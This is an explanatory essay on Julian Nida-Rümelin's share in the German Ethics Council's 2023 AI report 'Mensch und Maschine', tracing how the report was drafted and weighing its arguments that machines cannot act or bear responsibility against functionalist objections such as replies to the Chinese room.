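# Julian Nida-Rümelin and the German Ethics Council's 2023 report on artificial intelligence

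## What is the German Ethics Council, and what was Nida-Rümelin's part in its AI report?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises the German parliament, the Bundestag, and the federal government on ethical questions in science, medicine and technology. On 20 March 2023 it published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), an Opinion of some 400 pages on artificial intelligence in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, known for a position he calls digital humanism, was then one of the Council's three deputy chairs and deputy spokesperson of the working group that drafted the text. The chapters carry no authors' names, so any claim about his share in the report, including the claim that it expresses his digital humanism, needs evidence. Some of that evidence comes from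 how the Council produces its texts.

### How the Council works

The Council's legal basis is the Ethics Council Act (Ethikratgesetz) of 16 July 2007, which took effect on 1 August 2007. The Council's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), includes the act and the Council's rules of procedure. Under the act, the Council follows the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, "especially" in the life sciences and their application to human beings. The word "especially" allows the Council to consider AI, which is not a life science. The Council had already published Opinions on related subjects, including big data and health in 2017 and robots in care in 2019.

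The Council has only advisory power. It informs the public, works with ethics councils abroad and writes Opinions (Stellungnahmen) with recommendations for politicians and lawmakers, who are free to ignore them. It can choose a subject itself, or the Bundestag or the government can commission an Opinion. In either case, the Bundestag and the government receive the text before publication. Members may not belong to a federal or state parliament or government.

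The act provides for 26 members, who must together represent scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns, as well as a range of ethical approaches and opinions. The president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years, with one reappointment possible. The Bundestag proposes half of the members and the government proposes the other half. The parliamentary groups put forward the names for the Bundestag's half. In April 2020 a majority of the Bundestag rejected the two candidates of the right-wing AfD, so the Council that wrote the AI report had 24 members. Members serve part-time alongside a professorship or, in one case, a bishop's office, and receive 500 euros per meeting.

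An Opinion starts in a working group of Council members, which chooses its own spokesperson and leads the drafting. Staff of the Council's permanent office help by researching the subject and writing contributions to publications. The spokesperson or a rapporteur then presents the draft to the full Council, which discusses it and adopts it, either in a meeting or by circulating the text. Plenary meetings are usually public, but working-group meetings are not. The act requires members and staff to keep non-public deliberations confidential, so outsiders have no minutes to consult to find out who wrote a given paragraph.

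Despite this secrecy, the act entitles members who disagree to express a dissenting view in the Opinion itself. Under the rules of procedure, members who reject a majority decision can insist on a separate statement (Sondervotum) alongside it, and if the Council publishes competing recommendations, it prints the names of the members who support each one. The AI report's table of contents lists no separate statement. This is some evidence of broad agreement, but it doesn't establish unanimity, because the Council does not name members who abstain and nobody has to use the right to dissent. The Council did openly record a split in one recommendation, reprinted in its newsletter, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2023). Some members want to ban technologies that track pupils' attention and emotions in school, while others would not rule them out for the future. The recommendation names no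 members, so Nida-Rümelin could be on either side.

### Nida-Rümelin and his time on the Council

When members introduced themselves in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2020), Nida-Rümelin said that his academic field was philosophy, in particular ethics and political theory, and that he had been minister of state for culture in Gerhard Schröder's first cabinet. He wanted to use both kinds of experience to make public debate on hard ethical questions as rational as possible. Two years earlier, he and Nathalie Weidenfeld had published *Digitaler Humanismus*, which set out the position he is now best known for in debates on AI.

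Digital humanism holds, roughly, that digital technology should extend human agency, that people are not machines, and that machines are not persons. Nida-Rümelin came close to this view, without using the term, when he spoke for the Council on 20 March 2023. He described a "double front" (doppelte Frontstellung) against the idea that a human being is an especially advanced machine and against the habit of interpreting AI in human terms. He added that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023) contains his statement and those of the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, who chaired the Council, and the philosopher Judith Simon.

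The Social Democratic (SPD) parliamentary group proposed Nida-Rümelin for the Council, the Bundestag confirmed him on 23 April 2020, and Schäuble appointed him as of 30 April, according to the German Ethics Council's *President of German parliament Wolfgang Schäuble appoints members* (2020). At its first meeting, on 28 May, the new Council elected Buyx as chair, with the lawyer Volker Lipp, the theoretical neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber and Nida-Rümelin as deputies (German Ethics Council, 2020).

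His term ended four years later, at the end of April 2024, as did those of 19 other members. The Council had announced in its annual report that he, Buyx and Lipp would leave. A press release by the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) from the following months lists the four members still in office, and he is not among them. He was therefore a deputy chair from the first request for the AI report until a year after its publication.

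### From Schäuble's request to publication

In October 2020 Schäuble himself asked the Council for a multidisciplinary Opinion on the ethical questions of the relationship between humans and machines. An English-language account of the finished report, *AI* (2023), describes this as a commission from the Bundestag, but the Council uses the weaker word "Bitte" (request). Buyx told the press that the Opinion was "also" a response to the request, and she named two of the Council's own reasons for writing it, that AI now reaches nearly everyone and that it keeps getting better.

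The working group began with an online public hearing on 25 February 2021, chaired by Simon. Four researchers who build and study such systems answered the members' questions: Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge from Tübingen on machine learning, Tanja Schultz from Bremen on cognitive systems, and Stefan Remy from Magdeburg on AI in neuroscience. The Deutscher Ethikrat (2021) had listed its questions in the papers for the hearing. The first was about the important differences between humans and machines, in material and in function. Later questions covered where the two are converging and what different concepts of intelligence contribute to judging partly autonomous systems.

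Von Luxburg had gathered from a preliminary conversation that the members were interested in strong AI, meaning an AI that would have mental states, insight and emotions of its own and not merely simulate them. This was 21 months before ChatGPT was released. In the published transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), she replied that she saw no intelligence anywhere in the systems of the day. A learning algorithm searches a space of possible functions for one that fits its training data. When it finds a solution that no human would have thought of, as in the board game Go, people are astonished and credit it with intelligence. She allowed that other speakers might disagree, and urged the Council to spend its time on immediate problems such as bias. The Council went on to deal with both strong AI and these immediate problems.

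Inge Molenaar and Ute Schmid later advised the Council on AI in schools, partly at a second hearing held in private. Matthias May advised it on algorithms in medical diagnosis. Schmid also helped with passages on computer science, and the legal scholars Wolfgang Schulz and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann helped with those on law.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Council's project was already far along. The Council published its report four months later, after more than two years of deliberation. ChatGPT was at most a late addition to the project, though the timing made the report look like a reaction to it. In her editorial for the newsletter, Buyx admitted that she had not expected ChatGPT to enter everyday life with such force, and pointed out that generative AI was only one of many forms of the technology the Council had considered.

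The report has three parts. The first covers technical and philosophical foundations, starting with the history of AI and how it works. In a chapter on intelligence, reason, action and responsibility, the Council then argues that machines cannot act in the full sense. The next chapter covers how people and technology shape each other, and provides the criteria for judging each use of AI in the rest of the report. The Council asks whether the use expands or diminishes human authorship (Autorschaft), a person's standing as the originator of his or her own actions and life, and how far it replaces people. In the second part, the Council applies these criteria to its four fields and makes separate recommendations for each. In the third, it discusses ten themes that recur across the fields, including privacy, the loss of skills, discrimination and transparency.

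The report's last page lists 22 Council members, while a press release from the same day lists 24, adding the nursing scientist Annette Riedel and the physician Josef Schuster. Lawyers and theologians are the largest groups among the 22, and the theologians include Protestant, Catholic and Muslim scholars. Other members include physicians, a neuroscientist, a systems biologist, a protein biotechnologist, and Stephan Kruip, who has cystic fibrosis and speaks for people with disabilities on the Council. Besides Nida-Rümelin, the philosophers include Simon, who works on the ethics of digital technology, Armin Grunwald, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, and Sigrid Graumann, who is also a biologist.

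The one external expert, listed below the members, is Carl Friedrich Gethmann, also a philosopher. His term on the Council ended on 13 February 2021, twelve days before the hearing, but he stayed in the working group until the report was finished. He is important to the question of authorship because any philosophical passage in the report could in principle have come from him, Simon, Grunwald or Graumann as easily as from Nida-Rümelin.

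### Deputy spokesperson

All of these philosophers belonged to the working group "Mensch und Maschine", which was unusually large. The annual report lists 17 people, including Gethmann, so two thirds of the Council helped prepare the draft. The two groups writing other Opinions that year had six and five members.

The sources disagree on Nida-Rümelin's position in the working group. Introducing him to the press on 20 March 2023, Buyx called him "AG-Sprecher", spokesperson of the working group, and the phrase remains in the written version that the Council corrected a week later. In the next sentence she gave Simon the same title. The other sources indicate that Simon was the spokesperson and Nida-Rümelin her deputy. The Council described them this way in its press release that day (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), and the English version lists her as "Chair" of the group and him as "Vice-Chair"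 (German Ethics Council, 2023). The newsletter and the annual report agree. Simon had also introduced herself as the group's spokesperson at the hearing two years earlier, so there is no sign that the roles changed. Buyx was most likely using the title as shorthand for two colleagues who led the group together.

The distinction matters somewhat because, under the rules of procedure, the spokesperson or a rapporteur presents a group's draft to the full Council. A deputy has no particular right over the text, and being a deputy chair of the Council did not give Nida-Rümelin one either.

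The press conference is more informative because the three speakers divided the report by subject. Presenting a chapter is weaker evidence of someone's part in the report than writing it, since the text by then belonged to the whole Council, but the speakers' subjects were hardly chosen at random.

| Subject | Chapter | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and overall result | – | Buyx |
| Philosophical foundations | 3 | Nida-Rümelin |
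| Relations between people and technology | 4 | Simon |
| Medicine | 5 | Buyx |
| Schools | 6 | Nida-Rümelin |
| Public communication | 7 | Nida-Rümelin |
| Public administration | 8 | Simon |
| Cross-cutting themes | 10 | Simon |

Buyx covered medicine, her own professional field. Simon, who researches digital technology, covered public administration, the ten themes and the chapter that sets out the standard for assessing AI. Nida-Rümelin covered the philosophy and two of the report's four fields. The press release follows the same pattern. Buyx states the basic rule that AI must not diminish human flourishing, and Simon warns that the same system can help some people and harm others. Nida-Rümelin gives the philosophical conclusion: "Artificial intelligence cannot substitute human intelligence, responsibility, or judgment."

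Nida-Rümelin opened his first statement with a passage from Ludwig Wittgenstein on whether a machine could think, and referred his listeners to the third chapter for the full argument. He also explained that the Council writes "Künstliche Intelligenz" with a capital K throughout, as a proper name, because it holds that the features of human intelligence and reason do not carry over to machines. On schools, he began with a concept of education centred on the ability to be the author of one's own life (Lebensautorschaft) before turning to tutoring software and classroom data. On public communication, he discussed the power of private platforms over what people read and may say, and closed by asking whether democracy needs an alternative digital infrastructure under public responsibility.

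## Why does the report say that machines cannot act or bear responsibility?

Nida-Rümelin told the press that people cannot hand over their responsibility to machines. The Council argues for this in the report's 48-page third chapter, where it asks what intelligence, reason, action and responsibility require. It defends its answers against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined entirely by what it does.

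### Three kinds of AI

The German Ethics Council sorts AI into narrow, broad and strong. Narrow AI simulates human abilities in a single domain, such as reading X-ray images, and in early 2023 the Council classed nearly every application as narrow. Broad AI works across domains. The language model GPT-3 was moving towards broad AI because it could write about almost anything, but it handled only language. Narrow and broad AI differ in degree, while strong AI would differ from both in kind because it would have a mind of its own.

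The Council presupposes this leap. It admits that behaviourists, who hold that mental states are only dispositions to behave, see no point in distinguishing a perfect simulation of understanding from understanding itself. If a humanoid robot had human gestures and flawlessly simulated every human cognitive ability, a behaviourist would have no reason to call it less intelligent than a person. The Council sides with those who would still ask whether the robot understood, hoped or feared anything.

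The Council is firm that the language systems of its day understand none of the words they process, because they work only with the probabilities of word combinations and some of their mistakes suggest a lack of understanding. The members could not agree about later systems. According to a footnote, it "remained disputed" whether the lack of genuine understanding is a feature only of present and foreseeable systems or holds in principle. Buyx did not mention this disagreement when she told the press that the short answer to whether even future machines could act intentionally was no. Although the footnote is about understanding rather than action, it bears on her answer because a machine that understood nothing could hardly intend anything.

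The Council holds that even the word "intelligence" is best read as a metaphor when applied to machines. A computer, for example, stores far more than a person can remember, but it takes in data indiscriminately, according to its specifications, while people sort their memories by what they mean in context. We therefore can't infer from the name "artificial intelligence" that machines have a human kind of mind, though this doesn't by itself show that they lack a mind.

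### What acting and being responsible require

Responsibility requires not only intelligence but also practical reason, the capacity to act rightly and coherently over a long time and so to lead a good life. The Council lists eight abilities that belong to practical reason, without claiming that the list is complete. They include understanding moral words such as "right" and "wrong" and using them to fit the situation, weighing conflicting goods, justifying a judgement to others, and controlling one's impulses enough to act on it.

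According to the Council, an algorithm fixes in advance how a rule relates to a case, while a judge or teacher often works out what a rule means by applying it to the case at hand. The Council grants that AI may partly overlap with practical reason, especially in following rules. But it insists that the eight abilities depend on one another and belong to a human nature in which body and mind are united.

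In the narrow sense that the Council takes from ethics and law, acting means doing something purposefully, intentionally and under control, or deliberately leaving something undone. This definition rests on the idea of authorship, which enables people to guide their actions by maxims they set themselves. People who follow an authority or a tradition still count as authors, because they can take a stance on it, for example by resisting or giving in.

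The Council analyses responsibility as a relation with five places: who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before whom and under which norm. One of its examples is a system that automatically evaluates data and decides whether to grant a loan. In its only sentence on this example, the Council makes people responsible for developing and using the system ethically. Its general account suggests how to fill in the remaining places.

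| Place | In the credit decision |
|---|---|
| Who | The developers of the system and the bank managers who put it to use |
| For what | Developing, choosing and using the system, with the foreseeable results |
| Towards whom | The applicant, and the bank staff who have to work with the output |
| Before whom | Their own conscience, other people and, in law, the state |
| Under which norm | For example, the principle of not harming others |

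The report treats software only as part of what people are responsible for, even when nobody intended the result. The Council's example of negligence is a programmer who makes a foreseeable and avoidable mistake in programming a self-driving car, which later injures someone in traffic. A mistake that leads to an applicant being wrongly denied a loan would be similar.

### The personhood argument

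Why can the software not stand in the first row, beside the managers? The Council's answer comes to this:

1. Only persons can bear moral responsibility.
2. If machines could act, they could bear responsibility, and people would have to count them as persons.
3. Acting requires intentions, and machines have none.
4. So machines cannot act.
5. So machines cannot bear responsibility, and it remains with the people behind them.

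The conclusion that machines cannot bear responsibility requires the premise that only those who can act can be responsible. It does not follow from the stated premises that whoever can act can be responsible and that machines cannot act. The Council also holds the missing premise, and adding it makes the argument valid.

The second premise belongs to another argument. The Council reasons that because it would be inappropriate to treat machines as persons, now or in the foreseeable future, they cannot be capable of responsible action. This argument is weaker because the Council describes persons as actors who answer for their behaviour and can weigh reasons. Anyone who denies that machines are persons in this sense has already denied that they act and deliberate, which is the point in dispute.

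The principle behind the second premise also seems to be false. In another footnote, the Council mentions that researchers discuss primates and crows as possible exceptions to the rule that animals cannot act in the narrow sense. If crows do act, the principle implies that they are responsible and are persons, which hardly anyone believes. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) makes a similar point against the philosophical ethics of AI in general. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, a system to which people can ascribe purposes. Every moral agent must be an intentional system, but infants and complex animals are intentional systems without being moral agents. Spiegel suggests that people could regard AI in the same way.

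The Council could give up the principle and keep its conclusion, but it would then have to accept that a machine might act without being responsible for anything. Calling a machine an agent would no longer be a step towards calling it a person, so the Council would have less reason to object to the term.

### Do machines have no purposes?

The Council introduces the premise that machines have no intentions as a supposition. In the official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), the German Ethics Council writes that it is paradoxical to attribute actions to machines, assuming "that machines do not operate purposively". Two pages later in the full text, it asserts that technical artefacts can change the world and cope flexibly with difficult problems, but do not do so intentionally. In the next paragraph, it adds that it "seems sensible" to reserve the word "action" for humans, so as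 not to inflate the class of actors. That may be a good reason to restrict the word, but it is not evidence about whether machines have intentions.

Another footnote makes the premise harder to defend. In it, the Council holds that an action can be explained by its purpose or by its causes, and that the choice depends on which explanation suits the context, not on which is true. A critic can then ask why explaining a machine's behaviour by its purposes should be false, and not merely unhelpful in ethics and law.

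Some philosophers contradict the premise. Schießl (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, reported on an October 2023 conference at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, where Benjamin Rathgeber argued that the real novelty of AI is that the technology itself sets purposes. Michael Reder, who led the conference, held that no machine will be able to act morally, because machines have no consciousness. The two views are compatible if something can have purposes without being conscious of them.

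One way to test whether something has beliefs and desires is Dennett's intentional stance, which means attributing them to it and seeing whether they predict its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this works better for animals than for language models. Observers have a fair idea of what a dog wants, so they can infer from its behaviour what it believes about unattended food. With language models, nobody is sure which drives to assume, if any. On this evidence, the Council was right to begin with a supposition but had no grounds for turning it into an assertion. Rathgeber's claim also needs more support.

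A defender of the report can fall back on the claim that machines have no purposes of their own. A navigation program chooses intermediate goals, but a person gave it the destination. But people owe many of their goals to evolution and upbringing. On the Council's account of authorship, a person's goal is their own because they can take a stance on it, which requires much more than pursuing it efficiently.

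Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar argument about language models. Responsibility requires an agent who makes commitments and regards the action as his or her own, and a language model's output commits it to nothing. Its answers vary because the program draws each word partly at random from a range of probable ones, which Keshet does not count as choosing. Keshet also distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. A language model's output has only the derived kind, like a map, which is about a city only because people use it that way. A thought about the city has the intrinsic kind because it needs no user.

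Keshet argues, in part, that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how the model works. The Council describes language systems in much the same way. Elsewhere in the chapter, it responds to some neuroscientists' argument that brain processes rule out free will. It replies that even if every mental process has its basis in the brain, this does not count against the role of reasons, because descriptions of neurons and descriptions of reasons belong to different levels of language and cannot conflict. By the same reasoning, describing a machine in terms of probabilities does not by itself rule out reasons in the machine, so the Council needs some further difference between people and machines.

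### The case against functionalism

Functionalists deny that there is such a difference in principle. If a pain or an intention consists in what it does, then different materials can produce it, and a computer could in principle have one. The Council regards this theory as a source of the animist half of the "machine paradigm", the view that machines have minds. (The materialist half is the view that people are machines.)

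The Council first takes up an argument against behaviourism by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism who later turned against it. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", people who feel pain but never show it. If pain were only a disposition to scream or cry, they could not be in pain. The example is a problem for the Turing test, which judges a machine by its answers alone. Fuchs (2021) likewise objects that Turing defines thinking purely as output. A functionalist can accept Putnam's example, because functionalism allows for inner states, and hidden pain can still affect a super-Spartan's other thoughts and wishes.

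Thomas Nagel argues against functionalism itself. He says that however much people learn about a bat's echolocation, they can't know what it is like to be the bat. Nagel accepts that mental states cause behaviour and can be described by their functions, but he denies that such a description is complete, because it leaves out the quality of experience. But if outsiders have no access to another being's experience, they cannot conclude from this that a machine has none. Nagel's argument is also about experience, while the Council's premise is about intentions. Connecting the two requires the further claim that only a being with experience can intend anything, and the Council gives no separate argument for this when it discusses Nagel.

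The third argument is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. In the Council's version, a person sits in a room and receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot. The person looks up each question's number in a table, finds the number of the matching answer and passes that prepared answer out. Outsiders may think that the person knows Chinese, but neither the person nor the room as a whole does. Only whoever matched the answers to the questions needed to know Chinese. The Council concludes that software understands nothing and decides nothing, because it too assigns outputs to inputs by rules.

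Searle's own story is slightly different. He imagined himself carrying out a whole AI program that supposedly understood Chinese, as von Bülow (1990) recounts in *Chinesische Zimmer, Turnhallen und Gehirne*. The difference matters because a trained network is not a table of questions and answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, so nobody could prepare an answer to each. A language model computes its reply from numbers that training has adjusted to fit patterns in text, and it can do so for a question that nobody has asked before. The Council explains in its chapter on technology that even specialists with access to the code cannot fully trace the strategies that such systems develop in training. So nobody matched the answers to the questions, and the nearest equivalent is the many people who wrote the training texts without ever seeing the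 questions.

Searle's own version avoids this problem but faces an older objection, the systems reply. It holds that the person in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, program and notes understands Chinese. The Council dismisses this in half a sentence. Such a bare denial is plausible for a lookup table, but it assumes what the argument should prove if the program keeps track of a conversation, draws conclusions and corrects itself. Searle answered that the person could memorize the program, and would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that the person would then be running a second system without sharing its knowledge.

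Patricia and Paul Churchland, the two critics whom von Bülow discusses, compared Searle's room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark because they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Similarly, the Churchlands argued, nobody would notice any understanding in a person who shuffles symbols by hand, but this doesn't prove that symbol processing can never amount to understanding.

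Functionalists can say something similar about intentions. An intention is a state that arises from beliefs and goals, guides planning, and persists through obstacles until the aim is reached or no longer worth pursuing. On their view, a machine with a state that does all this has a real intention. Functionalists think that the mind is like addition, in that simulating it produces the real thing, while Searle and the Council think that it is like a storm, which makes nobody wet when it is simulated. The thought experiments do more to illustrate this disagreement than to settle it.

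Recent work on language models distinguishes whether the words a model produces are about anything from whether the model means anything by them, while the Council treats these as one question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal by Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning. On this theory, words that perform their function by mapping onto a state of affairs in the world are about that state and can be true or false. Grindrod argues that language models use such a mapping between their internal states and the world. If so, the Council is wrong to deny that their output refers to a reality beyond language. The paper replies that the theory leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, and so doesn't justify ascribing mental properties to it. The Council could therefore still be right about the model's intentions,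 even if Grindrod is right about its words. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

### Can a machine simulate thinking?

The Council's alternative to functionalism is embodied reason. It follows the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who distinguished the living body with which people feel and move (Leib) from the body as a physical object (Körper). People relate to the world and to each other through the living body, and much of what they know is know-how that no collection of facts can replace. Remembering is also interpretation that depends on a person's bodily and social situation, unlike retrieving a stored record. The Council concludes that one cannot turn all this background knowledge into formal rules, that thinking therefore cannot be simulated, and that AI development reaches its limits here.

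Three pages later, the Council expects that software will increasingly simulate human abilities and in many cases surpass them. It had also defined strong AI as going beyond a "possibly perfect" simulation of human cognition, so it must have thought such a simulation conceivable. These passages are consistent with the claim about thinking only if "thinking" means a lived process and "abilities" means what an observer can measure. A machine could then write, plan and give advice better than any person without thinking. But on this reading, the claim doesn't limit what AI can do, although the Council presents it as a limit. If the claim is instead about performance, the Council contradicts it in its conclusion.

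The appeal to formal rules is also weaker against trained networks than against the expert systems of earlier decades. Programmers wrote down an expert system's rules one by one, whereas a trained network learns regularities from examples, including many that nobody has ever put into words.

### What AI systems can and cannot refute

Several of the Council's claims about the performance of AI systems have held up badly when tested against the systems available by late 2026. In 2023 it judged that generally intelligent behaviour was still far off, even in purely functional terms. That judgement is out of date for work at a computer, because current systems handle images as well as text and work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Council also required a humanoid body, which such work does not need. It inferred from the systems' mistakes that they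 lacked understanding, and this inference has weakened as the systems have improved. Its forecast that software would often surpass people has come true.

The Council calls it questionable whether a machine could ever sustain a coherent practice guided by reasons, and the evidence on this point is less clear. An agent that works on a long project without losing track of what it is doing shows some coherence. Experimenters can also change the reasons it receives and check whether its behaviour changes, but this can't establish whether the agent recognises them as reasons.

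As Nida-Rümelin understands the claim that machines have no intentions, no performance by a machine could refute it. He opened his statement to the press with a passage from Wittgenstein about intention seen from outside: whatever phenomenon one saw, "it could never be the intention". For the same reason, poor performance cannot support the claim, and GPT-3's blunders were never evidence for it. Taken strictly, the passage also applies to people, whose intentions are no easier to see from outside.

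The Council argues differently about people, who resent, forgive and thank one another. These attitudes make sense only towards someone they take to be free and accountable. The Council considers this practice so basic to human life that no scientific theory could make people give it up. That is a reason to keep holding people responsible, whatever one thinks about machines. Even if the credit system had intentions, the bank's managers would have to answer for using it, much as employers can be liable for their employees, who clearly have intentions.

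## Which parts of the reasoning are Nida-Rümelin's, and which are not?

Nida-Rümelin's philosophy is easiest to recognise in the report's third chapter, where the Council discusses reason, freedom and responsibility and rejects the machine paradigm. Other members influenced that chapter too, and in the fourth chapter the Council presents theories according to which machines can act. The evidence about who shaped a passage comes from the text, its footnotes and the drafters' public statements.

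### His works in the footnotes

The report's bibliography includes nine works that Nida-Rümelin wrote alone or with others. Eight appear in the footnotes to the third chapter. The ninth is a 2020 book on democracy, *Die gefährdete Rationalität der Demokratie*, whose subject fits the chapter on public communication that he presented to the press.

The first footnote of the third chapter cites only Nida-Rümelin. It lists two essays from a 2022 legal handbook on AI, one about the terms "strong" and "weak" AI and one titled "Digitaler Humanismus". In the chapter itself, the Council refers to "humanist" philosophy but doesn't use his label "Digitaler Humanismus".

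Three of the other works are books on practical reason (2020), human freedom (2005) and responsibility (2011). The Council calls reason, freedom and responsibility a triad that shapes everyday morality and the law. People are responsible for what they do because they are free, and they are free authors of their lives only if they can respond to reasons, which the Council calls being "affected by reasons". A reason counts in favour of an action in its own right, not just because the action serves some wish. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house, for example, has a reason to turn up even if they would rather stay in bed.

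The Council also takes the contested position on freedom in this section that people who could not have decided otherwise are not responsible. It concedes in a footnote that some philosophers, most prominently Harry Frankfurt, disagree. It rejects Moritz Schlick's view that moral norms are only instruments for steering behaviour, and adds that norms would steer behaviour less well if people regarded them that way.

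The Council hardly cites Nida-Rümelin in the section that looks most like his work, so counting citations would miss the resemblance. The section's subjects closely match those of the three books, but it cites Thomas Scanlon and Christoph Halbig for the claim that reasons are normative in themselves, and Peter Strawson on resentment and forgiveness. Nida-Rümelin's book on freedom appears only near the end, alongside works by Strawson and Christine Korsgaard, to support the claim that talk of neurons and talk of reasons cannot conflict.

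It would also be a mistake to credit Nida-Rümelin with every passage that cites him. When the Council introduces the idea of authorship, it cites 33 pages of his book on practical reason, but the same footnote also cites the Council's 2017 Opinion on big data. He joined in 2020, so the Council already had its own work to draw on for this idea, even if he later gave it more weight. Elsewhere it cites him on narrower points, such as acting under uncertainty and a programmer's negligence. These references show that the drafters knew his work and thought it relevant, but a colleague could have added any of them.

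### Machines, minds and meaning

The evidence that the reasoning is Nida-Rümelin's is stronger for the machine paradigm, because a citation and his own public statements both support it. The Council cites *Digitaler Humanismus*, his book with Weidenfeld, for the idea of the world as one all-embracing algorithm. It then explains how the materialist version of the paradigm follows from the distinction between hardware and software. An engineer can describe a computer purely as hardware, with each state determined by the one before it, without mentioning what the symbols mean. If people work the same way, genes and sensory stimuli determine the sequence of their bodily states, and talk of reasons and freedom is a collective illusion.

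Nida-Rümelin opposed both this view and its animist counterpart when he spoke of a "double front" at the press conference.

Nida-Rümelin's part in the best-known sentence of this section is harder to establish. After discussing the Chinese room, the Council says that software systems "are not semantic machines", because the symbols have meaning only for the people who write and use the program. The claim has no footnote to Nida-Rümelin, but the Wittgenstein passage he chose for the press contains a similar thought. The version in the statements that Buyx and her colleagues gave that day continues past the remark that no phenomenon could be the intention. Wittgenstein wrote that an intention must contain what is intended, whereas any phenomenon considered by itself would be complete, concerned with nothing, and would lie there "dead". The symbols in Searle's room are dead in this sense until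 someone who knows Chinese reads them. The parallel makes Nida-Rümelin a plausible source for the Council's passage, but Searle's argument is so widely known that any philosopher in the group could have written it.

### Other hands in the third chapter

Much of the attack on functionalism more likely comes from Franz-Josef Bormann, a Catholic theologian and member of the Council. The Council cites pages 48 to 51 of a text he published in 2021 for its account of practical reason. About twenty pages later, it cites the same text from page 51 onwards when it blames behaviourist and functionalist assumptions for the belief that machines think. Bormann may have drafted both passages, or a colleague may have worked from his text. Either way, one can't credit the whole case against functionalism to Nida-Rümelin.

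The section on intelligence has little to do with either of them. In it the Council explains how psychologists construct intelligence tests, why the average score is 100, and why many of them assume a general factor that accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in performance. It cites work on creativity by the gerontologist Andreas Kruse, who worked on the report until he left the Council in March 2022. Gethmann may have influenced the wording of a footnote on omissions, which uses "Handlungsschema" (action schema), a technical term of the Erlangen School, the philosophical tradition to which he belongs. But vocabulary is weak evidence, since colleagues who work together for two years pick up one another's terms.

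The section on embodied reason is the one most clearly based on other thinkers' work, and it doesn't cite Nida-Rümelin. The Council relies there on Merleau-Ponty and on Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher. Fuchs describes how the living body becomes familiar with its surroundings, is moved by other people, imitates them and finally takes on postures and roles that become second nature. On this view, people are social and cultural beings through their bodies before they can reflect or speak. To explain how a moral conviction can move anyone to act, the Council adds John McDowell's idea that insight and desire are inseparable in moral experience.

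He nevertheless supported its conclusion in public, telling the press that human reason is inseparable from the living body, which is part of a person's identity. His support doesn't show whether he learned this idea from colleagues or had held it all along.

The argument from meaning and the argument from the body also have different consequences. If reason depends on a living body, then an artificial organism that grew up among people, felt pain and needed food might one day reason. If the Wittgenstein passage is right, having a body would not help, because it is one more phenomenon that outsiders can observe. The Council presents both arguments as a single case and doesn't say which should prevail if they led to different conclusions.

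### Theories on which machines do act

The fourth chapter differs more sharply from the third, and there is direct evidence of who worked on it. According to a March 2023 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, Grunwald contributed his expertise on technological change, technology assessment and digital transformation. The chapter opens with these subjects. The Council contrasts technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt, with social constructivism, the view that people shape technology through their decisions, and finds both too simple. Before its closing section, the chapter cites Grunwald three times and never cites Nida-Rümelin. Simon presented the chapter to the press.

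Here the Council also recommends the work of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who found that people improvise more often than they plan. Her finding fits awkwardly with the third chapter's definition of action as purposeful and controlled. The Council then turns to three theories of agency. They are easiest to compare by applying them to one of the Council's own examples, a program that rejects job applications before anyone in the personnel department has seen them.

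In actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. The program is then an actor in the hiring process, alongside the personnel staff and the applicants. The Council notes that this is a very weak concept of action, but sees an advantage in it, because researchers who reserve action for autonomous persons tend to overlook how much difference technical systems make. But the theory leaves open how action and responsibility are connected.

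In the third chapter, the Council had set this same theory aside in a footnote. It explained that because ethical questions are so closely tied to freedom and responsibility, it would put the humanist perspective at the centre and not treat other perspectives separately. A single author planning both chapters would hardly have dismissed the theory in a footnote and then discussed it at length.

The sociologist Werner Rammert looks for a middle way. He speaks of agency that is distributed between people and machines, and he distinguishes three levels of it:

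- **Causality:** being able to bring about a change. The program does this when it removes an application from the pile.
- **Contingency:** being able to act otherwise. The program could have kept the application, and it "chooses" between the two outcomes.
- **Intentionality:** being able to interpret and steer one's own behaviour. Rammert reserves this level for people, and so only people can be responsible.

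The second level creates a difficulty that the Council doesn't discuss. In the third chapter, the Council makes the ability to decide otherwise a condition of human freedom, and in the fourth it reports without objection that machines can act otherwise. The two phrases must mean different things, or machines would already meet one of the conditions of freedom. Presumably a free person chooses on the basis of reasons, while Rammert requires only that more than one outcome is possible. But then the difference between people and machines depends entirely on intentionality.

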